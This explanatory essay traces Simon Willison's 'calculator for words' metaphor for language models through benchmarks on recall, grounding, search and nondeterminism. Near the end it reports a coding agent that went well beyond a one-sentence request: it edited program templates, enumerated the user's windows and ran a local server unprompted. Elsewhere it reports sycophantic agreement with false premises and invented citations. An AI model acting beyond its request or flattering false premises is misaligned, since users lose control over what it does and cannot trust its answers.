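# Simon Willison's "calculator for words" metaphor for language models

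## What Willison proposed in 2023 and why

"Calculator for words" is a metaphor for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Simon Willison proposed it in a blog post of 2 April 2023, *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*. He advised giving these programs text to work on and being wary of asking them for facts.

Willison is a software developer who co-created the web framework Django and wrote Datasette, an open source tool for exploring and publishing data. He says he has blogged since 2002. Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025* ranks him first among individual bloggers on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, for the third year in a row.

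A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text, answer questions and rewrite passages. Willison's talk *Making Large Language Models work for you* (2023) describes an LLM as a file, a huge block of numbers that a computer does arithmetic with. Engineers call these numbers parameters, and training sets them. Given "The capital of France is", the program calculates that "Paris" is the most likely next word. A chatbot works the same way, except that the software writes the conversation out as a script and the model fills in the assistant's next line.

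The prompt is the text given to the model, including any instructions and any supplied text, which is material the user pastes in for the model to work on. Recall is when the model has no document or search to draw on and answers from what it learned in training. A hallucination is a fluent statement that neither the facts nor the supplied text support. Willison encountered one while preparing his talk, when he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how influential a 2022 paper on prompting had been. Claude replied, wrongly on every point, that DeepMind researchers had published the paper in 2021 to present a model called Gopher.

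### The mistake and the argument

In the post, Willison criticizes the use of ChatGPT as a search engine, a habit he kept seeing. He didn't think the habit was foolish, since ChatGPT answers whatever people ask it. He acknowledged that this works fine for many queries, but using it this way also gets people into trouble.

An example came to light within weeks. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, a lawyer named Schwartz asked ChatGPT for past cases that supported his argument, and ChatGPT invented several. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison pieced the story together from the court documents. At a hearing that June, Schwartz's lawyer said that Schwartz "thought he was dealing with a standard search engine" (Fortune, 2023).

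Set out as premises, the argument of the post runs like this:

1. A model answers any question put to it.
2. It is too small to keep every fact in its training text.
3. Its answers sound right whether or not they are, so the reader has to check them.
4. Where people disagree, a search engine lets the reader compare the versions and consider who stands behind each. A model might return some kind of average of them instead, with the sources out of sight.
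5. Training fits a model for work with language, and that is where it excels.

Willison concludes that people should use a language model for language work and paste any particular facts the job needs into the prompt. He doesn't spell out the parallel with a pocket calculator, but it is easy to see. A calculator works on the numbers its user enters and supplies none of its own.

The first three premises depend on one another. A limited memory would do little harm in a program that returned an error when it had no answer, or in one whose wrong answers looked wrong. The point about disagreement is separate and would hold for a model of any size, since even if the model remembered every opinion on a question perfectly, the reader still wouldn't know whose opinion it had given. Willison makes this point cautiously and adds that people sometimes want an average.

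I find the fifth premise the least well supported, at least as the post argues it. Willison points to the name "language model" and to what the models have been trained to do. But training to predict the next word rewards "Paris" after "The capital of France is" just as it rewards good grammar, so the training goal alone doesn't distinguish recalling facts from working with language. Willison came close to making this point himself in August, when he observed that a model answers a factual question and writes a poem in the same way, by continuing a text.

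In March, a few weeks before the post, Willison had run LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on his laptop, and recorded the results in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. The model continued "The first man on the moon was" with Neil Armstrong's name, age and landing date, all correct as far as he could tell. When he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it gave suggestions such as "The Stag and Doe Café", which he called rubbish. He couldn't get it to summarize at all. He attributed the bad puns to the model's size, and the trouble with instructions to its lack of instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model like ChatGPT to carry out requests. The skill with language that the metaphor refers to therefore depends on this extra training as well as on text prediction.

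The post lists the jobs that suit a calculator for words:

- summarizing an essay
- answering a question from paragraphs the user provides
- pulling the facts out of an article as bullet points
- rewording a text to be more "punchy", "professional" or "sassy"
- suggesting titles, which Willison counts as a form of summary
- finding a word from a description of it, as a very good thesaurus might
- play, such as a rewrite in the voice of a 17th-century pirate, or a business lesson illustrated with sea otters who rent out kayaks

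Most of these start from supplied text. The thesaurus doesn't, and neither does all of the play: one of his examples asks how Alexander Hamilton would rebut an argument, which takes some recall of Hamilton. What the less tidy items share is that a wrong answer costs little, because the user can see at once whether a word fits or a joke works. (The post also notes that some models, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard among them, could already run searches and put the results into their own prompts.)

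### The blurry JPEG

For his claim about size, Willison relies on *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), an essay that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had published in The New Yorker that February. Willison had called it "a brilliant analogy" in a short link post of the same title. He also noted that he and Chiang were guests on the same radio programme in early March.

Chiang begins with a 2013 incident in which workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan. The plan's three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier compressed each scanned page by storing similar-looking patches once and reusing them. This is lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, as JPEG does with photographs. Lossless compression allows the original to be restored exactly. The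 copier printed the wrong numbers clearly, which made the errors harder to notice than smudges would have been.

Chiang compared a language model to a lossy copy of the text on the Web, and its hallucinations to the crisp but wrong numbers that a lossy photocopy can contain. He also asked whether such a model could replace a search engine. He thought some blurriness was acceptable, such as restating information in different words, but that outright fabrication was unacceptable to someone looking for facts. He wasn't sure that engineers could remove the fabrication and keep the restating. Willison's advice to use the model for restating and get the facts from somewhere else can be read as a way around that problem.

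Within a week, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) objected that a JPEG is meant to recover one particular picture, whereas ChatGPT has no need to recover the Wikipedia article on a topic, because many different articles would explain the topic as well or better. The post instead uses the image of orange juice concentrate. Training takes out the randomness, as a factory takes out the water, and the program adds randomness back to get something like the original.

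That seems right about explanations. Cho makes a compatible point in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepting that both processes are lossy but adding that the kind of mismatch with the original that would be a defect in a photograph also lets a language model produce good sentences that nobody wrote before. But a court citation has only one correct form, and Schwartz got a plausible random member of the set of possible citations. Willison needs Chiang's comparison only for facts of that kind, so the objection doesn't undermine his use of it.

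### What a 3.9 GB file can hold

Willison's example of a model too small to know everything is LLaMA 7B, which fits in a 3.9 GB file. In his August talk, he put the training text for the LLaMA models at about 4.5 TB, roughly 1,150 times the size of that file.

Both numbers need adjusting. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, lists datasets that total about 4.75 TB, or 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Only the two larger models were trained on that many tokens. The 7B model was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens drawn in the same proportions, or roughly 3.5 TB of text, which is about 900 times the size of Willison's 3.9 GB file. The original model file was 13 GB, and Willison's version is smaller because it stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. The training text is about 270 times the size of the original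 file.

Even the lowest of these figures is far beyond what lossless compression can do. Chiang mentions an ongoing prize for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia as much as possible without losing any of it. When he wrote, the best entry was 115 megabytes, a ratio of less than nine to one. LLaMA 7B must therefore have lost a great deal of its training text.

The Web contains fewer facts than its volume of text suggests, because much of the text is repetition or phrasing. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by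 training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized.

I don't think the premise about size is wrong, but the ratio makes it look simpler than it is. The 2-bit figure applies when a model sees each piece of knowledge 1,000 times in training, and obscure facts appear far less often on the Web. The same paper finds that cutting a model down to 4 bits per parameter lowers its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. If that carries over to LLaMA, the file Willison cited could hold about 5 billion bits, roughly a third of the original's capacity.

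The ratio also doesn't show which facts were lost. That depends partly on which facts the model can reconstruct. In Chiang's example, a program that contains the formula force = mass × acceleration can discard many of the words on pages about physics and reconstruct them later. No formula gives the year a particular museum opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested arbitrary facts like this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models did no better than older ones of equal size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period. In this respect the 2023 premise has held up, since models still need more parameters to hold more arbitrary facts.

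Among arbitrary facts, the rarely mentioned ones go first. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of quiz questions and found that accuracy followed the count. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references for accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis they fitted the curve

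$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (the constants fit if one counts in billions), *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has some 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The curve implies that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. References are only one kind of fact, and all of these were in English, so the exact constants may not travel.

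The JPEG comparison is misleading here. Sag observes in *The Fallacy of Compression* that a JPEG or MP3 encoder discards the same categories of detail from every file by fixed rules, while a language model memorizes unevenly. Blur affects the whole of a blurry photograph, but LLaMA 7B could be accurate about Neil Armstrong and very unreliable about a provincial museum, with nothing in its prose to show the difference.

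### Calculators for writing

A similar phrase was already going around in January 2023. Romero (2023) collected several examples in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*. Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at Stanford, had told Bloomberg that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing", enhancing thinking and writing without replacing them. Kelly Gibson, a high school teacher, wanted chatbots to become "like calculators for writing". According to WIRED's *ChatGPT Has Entered the Classroom* (2023), Gibson, who had taught for 25 years, was alarmed at first but spent the winter break working out how to use the program in lessons.

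These people were talking about schools and skills. They argued that teachers had adapted to pocket calculators, which once looked like a way to cheat at arithmetic, and that the same could happen with essays. Romero objected that the comparison makes ChatGPT's problems look irrelevant. He argued that people who make the comparison pick out the flattering similarities, and that people stop questioning the phrase once they have heard it often enough. This objection applies less to Willison's version, since he uses it to explain what the program is bad at. But someone who hears the phrase without reading his post may well conclude that the program is as dependable as a calculator.

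Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used the calculator comparison as teachers did, to talk about education. Romero quotes him saying in January 2023 that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in math class, and that ChatGPT was a more extreme case. On 12 June, ten weeks after Willison's post, Altman spoke to about 700 students in Tokyo, according to Keio University's *Open Dialogue Session Held Between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Keio Students* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) reported the next day that he had called ChatGPT a new tool in education, "Sort of like a calculator for words". He was still talking about take-home essays and how teachers would have to change their teaching and assessment. The wording matches Willison's, but people had been comparing ChatGPT to a calculator for writing since January, so the match is weak evidence that Altman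 borrowed the phrase from him.

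## Working on supplied text and recalling facts

Willison's advice divides questions by where the facts in the answer come from. If a user pastes in a museum's leaflet and asks when the museum opened, the year is already in the prompt, and the model only has to find it. Without the leaflet, the model has to recall the year from its training. This division applies only to particular facts, since a model summarizing the leaflet still relies on its training for grammar and for what a museum is. Models that can run searches and read the results before answering are a harder case, because the facts they use may come from neither the user nor the training.

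### Recall

Claude gave its false account of a research paper in August 2023 even though the paper wasn't obscure and Willison had chosen the model with care. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* had shown in May 2022 that GPT-3 solved logic puzzles far more often if the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Willison asked Claude about it because the training data for OpenAI's models ended in September 2021 and Claude's was more recent.

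In the same talk he offered a rule of thumb for recall, which was to ask whether a friend who had just read the Wikipedia article could answer the question. Models train on Wikipedia, and he reasoned that their training data usually includes plenty of other text that agrees with it. He also relied on models' recall almost daily. He would ask one how to undo his last change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and get back the command `git reset HEAD~1`, without including a manual in the prompt. So in 2023 he used models more broadly than the slogan suggests, at least for facts he could test by running a command.

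The Wikipedia rule is too generous. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, and didn't let them search. GPT-5 got 56% right and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 15, got 76%. One question asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, which the friend with the article could easily give. The researchers kept only questions that five other models had all failed, so these scores are lower than a model would get on typical Wikipedia facts. But they do show that models can fail to recall facts that are in Wikipedia. By March 2026 the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 79%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

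A second test allows a comparison between recall and looking things up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 short questions, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and again favours ones that earlier models had got wrong. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% correctly, o3 52% and GPT-5 51%. GPT-5 answered about 44% incorrectly and declined only 5%. With tools such as search, performance was nearly perfect, though the paper gives no exact figure. This comparison is close to a direct trial of Willison's advice, because the questions stay the same and only the source of the facts changes.

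Recall has improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a recall test called AA-Omniscience on subjects that include law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy, yet Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

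Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%, but it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Someone who can't check the answers would be better off with Carbon.

These refusals weaken the first premise of the 2023 argument, that a model will answer anything. In the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a note to each question that called the test a guessing game and asked for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. A user who presses for an answer can therefore bring back much of the behaviour that Willison warned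 about.

### Supplied text

A model doesn't have to recall a fact that is in its prompt, but it can still write something different. Willison made this point about summaries in his August 2023 talk. When a model turns ten paragraphs into two, it writes new sentences, and he described this as "effectively hallucinating" a summary that one hopes will stay grounded in the article. This uses "hallucinating" loosely, since the article supports a faithful summary, but a model produces faithful and unfaithful summaries in the same way.

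The supplied text also has to fit within the model's input limit. At the time of the talk, ChatGPT could take about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words, and Claude 2 could take 100,000 tokens. In a long conversation, the earliest text dropped out of the prompt, and the user might not notice. ChatGPT could then answer a question about a document pasted in at the start from recall instead of from the document.

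To measure faithfulness to a document, Cheng and colleagues used a test called FACTS Grounding. It has 1,719 prompts, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as for a summary or explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers, failing any that makes even one claim the prompt doesn't support or is too vague to be useful.

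In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 74%. GPT-5 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 69% and o3 36%. Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the documents, although the prompts excluded tasks that need mathematics or expert knowledge.

The judges make mistakes too. The researchers compared them with human raters on 320 answers. GPT-5 rejected 27% of the answers the human raters had accepted as grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. Both also passed some answers the human raters had failed, but they were stricter overall, so the real scores are probably somewhat higher.

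Comparing these scores directly with the recall scores can't show whether the gap is as large as Willison's advice implies, because a recall question requires one fact, while a grounding prompt requires a long answer in which every claim counts. It is fairer to compare a company's main model with its lighter, cheaper version on each test separately. Cheng and colleagues tested four such pairs. The last column of the table comes from their search test, in which every model used the same search engine to answer 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps.

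| Main model → lighter model | Recall (% correct) | Supplied text (% passed) | Search (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5 mini | 55.8 → 16.0 | 69.6 → 58.3 | 77.7 → 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 → 30.7 | 74.2 → 69.9 | 63.9 → 60.0 |
| o3 → o4-mini | 57.1 → 20.5 | 36.2 → 29.3 | 74.8 → 66.2 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 Fast | 58.6 → 15.8 | 54.7 → 43.1 | 75.3 → 67.3 |

The lighter model loses between 32 and 43 points on recall, and no more than 12 on either of the other tests. This supports the division better than anything in the 2023 post. Whatever the companies take out to make a model cheaper reduces recall far more than the ability to work from a text. Some of the recall gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions, since facts that five other models couldn't recall are likely to be ones that only the largest models can. GPT-5 mini also declined to answer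 two thirds of the recall questions instead of guessing.

### Search as automated pasting

Willison built a small search-enabled system in January 2023, in 130 lines of the programming language Python. He followed a paper of October 2022 that had introduced a technique called ReAct. It works in a loop:

1. Instructions in the prompt tell the model that it can search, and how to ask for a search.
2. Given a question, the model writes a search request and stops.
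3. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model continues from the longer prompt, with either an answer or another request.

When Willison asked what England shares borders with, the model requested a Wikipedia lookup for "England". The returned summary mentioned Wales and Scotland, which the model gave as its answer. In a related method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a collection of documents and then puts the relevant passages into the prompt with the user's question. Willison told his audience that companies often assume they must train a model on their own documents, when this method is usually all they need.

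The loop explains how Willison could recommend against using ChatGPT as a search engine and, in the same post, accept that Bing and Bard worked as search engines. He saw it as equivalent to running a search by hand and pasting in the results, which he recommended. But he had also caught both products adding invented material to passages that should have come entirely from the search results.

The post doesn't discuss who chooses the text that the model works on. A person who pastes in an article has chosen it and usually has some idea of where it came from, but in a search-enabled model the software chooses, and it can choose badly. When Anthropic was building its research tool, its human testers noticed that early versions picked content farms, sites that churn out pages to rank well in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. The company added advice on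 judging sources to its prompts, as Willison reported in a June 2025 post collected on his page *36 posts tagged “ai-assisted-search”*.

### The change of mind

Willison (2025), in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*, wrote that he had wanted AI-assisted search for two and a half years. The 2023 versions disappointed him because they so often made up details that weren't in the search results. OpenAI's release of o3 and o4-mini with search changed his view in April 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out working notes before they answer, and they could run searches while writing the notes. They could also evaluate the results and search again if they were inadequate. He suspected that earlier systems had failed mainly because the Web is full of junk, and that recognizing it takes strong reasoning.

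In the example that impressed him most, he pasted in a program that depended on an outdated Google library and asked o4-mini to find the library's replacement and convert the code. The new library was too recent to be in the model's training data. After 21 seconds and several searches, the model returned a version that worked.

Willison hadn't spotted a hallucination from the new models, and he thought he might skip his own fact-checking when the stakes were low, though he still expected mistakes. He could have missed some, judging by tests from Cheng and colleagues in which o3 answered 75% of the search questions correctly but passed only 36% of the grounding prompts. The search test checks one short answer, while a long answer fails the grounding test if it contains a single unsupported claim. Someone who checks only the fact they asked for could use o3 for weeks without noticing a mistake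 elsewhere in its answers.

By September 2025, Willison had given up the advice "Don't use chatbots as search engines". In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, he wrote that it had been great advice for years "until it wasn't" (Willison, 2025). He found GPT-5 even better at search than o3. On SimpleQA Verified, though, GPT-5 recalled no more than o3 did. The improvement he noticed was in finding and using text, which had always been the models' strength under his metaphor.

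One of his September questions was about the official legal name of the University of Cambridge. In its notes, the model first recalled the name as "probably" the Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge, by analogy with Oxford's, with some doubt about the commas. It then searched, found the name on the university's own site, and answered after 19 seconds with a link. The recalled name was right, so the search added little beyond a citation, which Willison said he needed to be sure.

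The search that went wrong began when Willison was having dinner on the quay in Exeter, in a restaurant that seemed to go back into the cliff, and asked ChatGPT about its history. In under three minutes, ChatGPT confirmed that builders had cut the quay's buildings into the red sandstone in the 1820s and 1830s. It then offered to overlay the site on a map of the vaults. It looked up coordinates for the restaurant and the old warehouses, put them in a table and wrote code to plot them. The chart showed only three orange crosses on a white background, with no streets, river or cliff, and reading a latitude meant adding 50.71 to the number on the axis.

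Willison called it "a bit of a miss". The problem was that ChatGPT had offered a map but had nothing to draw it on, so the facts may have been fine. ChatGPT did better when he asked for existing diagrams. It found two PDFs, reported that neither contained a plan of the vaults, and named an archaeological report from 2000 that probably did but wasn't online.

Willison's good results also come partly from how he works. He always selects the slower "GPT-5 Thinking" setting, and he opens the notes to see how the model built its answer. When the stakes are higher, he still does research on a laptop with dozens of tabs open.

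### Bad premises and bad sources

Two months later Willison quoted an objection from Ben Stolovitz. Stolovitz uses language models to find papers that his own searches miss, but he distrusts the models because there is enough material in the world to support almost any position. In his experience, ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it" and supplies citations for it. Search doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, since an agreeable answer is more persuasive with references. The advice to supply one's own facts doesn't avoid the problem either, because a false premise in a question is also supplied text, and a model that relies on it will give a false answer.

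Errors in a source can cause a similar problem. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, showed that Google's AI Mode usually handled misinformation about a photograph correctly but sometimes repeated it. Willison agreed with him that the wrong answers weren't hallucinations, because they summarized what some web pages said. Caulfield's remedy was to ask AI Mode for the evidence for and against the photograph being real. Its reply was undecided at first but concluded that the photograph was fake.

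The largest study of search-enabled assistants among these sources is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They reviewed more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

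The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from the broadcasters' trade association AIB, gives these figures. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU and BBC saw improvement since an earlier BBC study, but cautioned that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Their companion guide to how assistants fail includes Stolovitz's complaint, which they list as sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, "including sycophancy".

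These results are much worse than the near-perfect scores that models reached on SimpleQA Verified with tools, but the tasks differ. Each SimpleQA question has one short, settled answer, while news changes from day to day and an answer about it makes many claims. The most common fault was poor sourcing, which a trivia test doesn't measure. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, where the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong. Linking to sources can address Willison's 2023 complaint about hidden sources, but readers couldn't have relied on what those answers said about their sources.

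## Where a language model is unlike a calculator

### Repeatability

Willison included the first objection to the metaphor in the post that introduced it. Andy Baio, a fellow blogger, had pointed out that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, while a language model gives a slightly different reply each time. Willison called this "a very good point" and told readers to keep it in mind.

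Chance plays no part in a calculator. As Boykis describes it, the machine converts each key press to binary digits and holds the number in memory until the user presses an operation key. A language model's calculation ends differently, with a score for every token that could come next, and the software still has to pick one. Chatbots usually pick by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the standard way of getting probabilities from scores:

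$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the scores matter.

Suppose a model is choosing among three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the formula raises *e* to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two runs agree if both pick the first word, both pick the second or both pick the third, so the chance of agreement is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 51%. Over twenty independent choices like this one, two runs would agree on all twenty about once in 700,000 tries.

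Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation. The first word's probability rises to 0.87. Two runs then pick the same word about 77% of the time, and they match on all twenty words about once in 210 tries. At a temperature of 0.1, they would match on all twenty more than 99% of the time.

In real text, each word choice depends on the earlier ones, because each word goes into the prompt for the next, so two runs that differ once continue from different texts. Often one word is also much more likely than the rest. After "The capital of France is", a model will write "Paris" on nearly every run. A short factual answer can therefore stay the same for years, while a long reply almost never repeats word for word.

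At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes this as deterministic selection, and in theory it should make a model as repeatable as a calculator. In practice it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

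The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so when two words are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

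The order changes with the number of other people using the server. The server processes requests in batches, and the software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Unlike a calculator's answer, a model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using it. Many engineers blamed the graphics chips that run the models, which do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. Willison (2025) had believed this too, but found the lab's case against it convincing. The lab showed that repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

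To fix this, the lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

Later work has reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, cut it from about 62% to 34%, and concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem. Serving a mix of customers was harder, because a single request for repeatable output could force a whole batch onto the slower routines. *LLM-42* (2026) found that this could cut the server's output by 56%, and suggested that it might be why companies mostly kept such modes for debugging. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time per token for two open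 models to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. The method also works with sampling, since a computer's random choices come from a starting number, called a seed, that can be reused to reproduce them.

How much this variation matters depends on the task. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. But when Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school-level maths problems under different server loads, with everything else unchanged, the answers to 33 of them changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that, in models that reason before answering, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning. It also finds that replies can change with the number and version of the chips, so a service that gives repeatable answers might still give different ones after a hardware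 upgrade.

A repeatable model could still be wrong every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions once at temperature 0 and 15 more times with sampling. On some questions, all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Large models made these errors about as often as small ones, or slightly more often, but made far fewer errors that varied from run to run. These models date from 2024, but newer reasoning models have a similar problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on 500 maths problems with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made wrong answers less common, but it raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match, from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger.

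Variation can even help someone who is checking facts. If a model names a different court case each time, the user has reason to doubt all of them. If ChatGPT always gave the same answer to the same question, Schwartz could have asked again and seen the same invented cases. A better check is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, and found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

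### Defined scope

Anthony Bucci's broader objection would apply even to a model whose output was repeatable. On 5 December 2023, Willison updated his post with a quotation from Bucci's essay *Word calculators don't add up*. Bucci wrote that a calculator has well-defined uses and a well-defined interface, and that its users know what to expect when they press the keys. He argued that chatbots built on language models have none of this and come instead with "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases".

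Willison had shown some sympathy for the point about interfaces. In a note on his page *2 items tagged “amelia-wattenberger”* (2023), he calls Amelia Wattenberger's case against chatbots convincing. She argues that good tools make it clear how to use them. Unlike a calculator's keys, which show most of what it can do, an empty text box shows nothing about what a chatbot can do. In October, Willison (2023) quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who saw a paradox in this. People can ask ChatGPT for anything, even things nobody has built a button for, but they soon have to memorize "obscure incantations" to get what they want.

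Bucci is a little generous to calculators. In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, Thimbleby (2000) reviewed a then state-of-the-art calculator and found its design confusing and its documentation inadequate. Most people understand the keys for basic arithmetic and perhaps little else. Still, a confusing key does the same thing each time, so its owner can learn it once.

Willison's 2026 accounts of coding agents are a harder test of the metaphor. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its prompt. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), he describes noticing an unwanted scrollbar in a program he was developing. He gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and a one-sentence request to look for the cause in the program's dependencies, then left the room.

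When he came back, a browser window was opening on his computer and going to the dialog box with the scrollbar. He hadn't asked for this and didn't think the agent could do it. He later worked out what had happened:

- The agent wrote test pages to reproduce the fault and opened them in Safari.
- To photograph them, it wrote a script that listed the windows on his machine and picked out the right one.
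- The dialog box opens only with a click or a keyboard shortcut, so the agent edited the program's own templates to simulate the key press 1.2 seconds after the page loaded.
- It then built a small web server on his machine to collect measurements of the text box.

At that point a guardrail switched the session to another model, Claude Opus, which kept using the same tricks and found and tested a fix. People don't need a report to find out what a calculator did, but Willison had Opus write one on the methods used, and said it was invaluable for piecing the story together.

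Language models are now used for a wide range of other tasks. *sqlite-utils 4.0rc2, mostly written by Claude Fable (for about $149.25)* (2026) describes how Willison used his phone in July to request a last review of one of his code libraries before its release. Claude Fable reported five problems serious enough to block the release, including one that silently lost data. He and Fable fixed them over 37 prompts, some of which he sent from a Fourth of July parade. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) describes how Claude used five microphones to locate the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 cm. It also describes a strategy game that Willison found boring. He told Claude Opus 5.5 to make it "a LOT more fun", and after the agent had playtested and rebalanced it for 12 hours, he found it deeply entertaining.

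Bucci was clearly right that the uses are open-ended. Willison, who has written about these models for years, told a conference in September that the only way to find the limits of the technology is to keep pushing until it stops working. He published the remark in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026).

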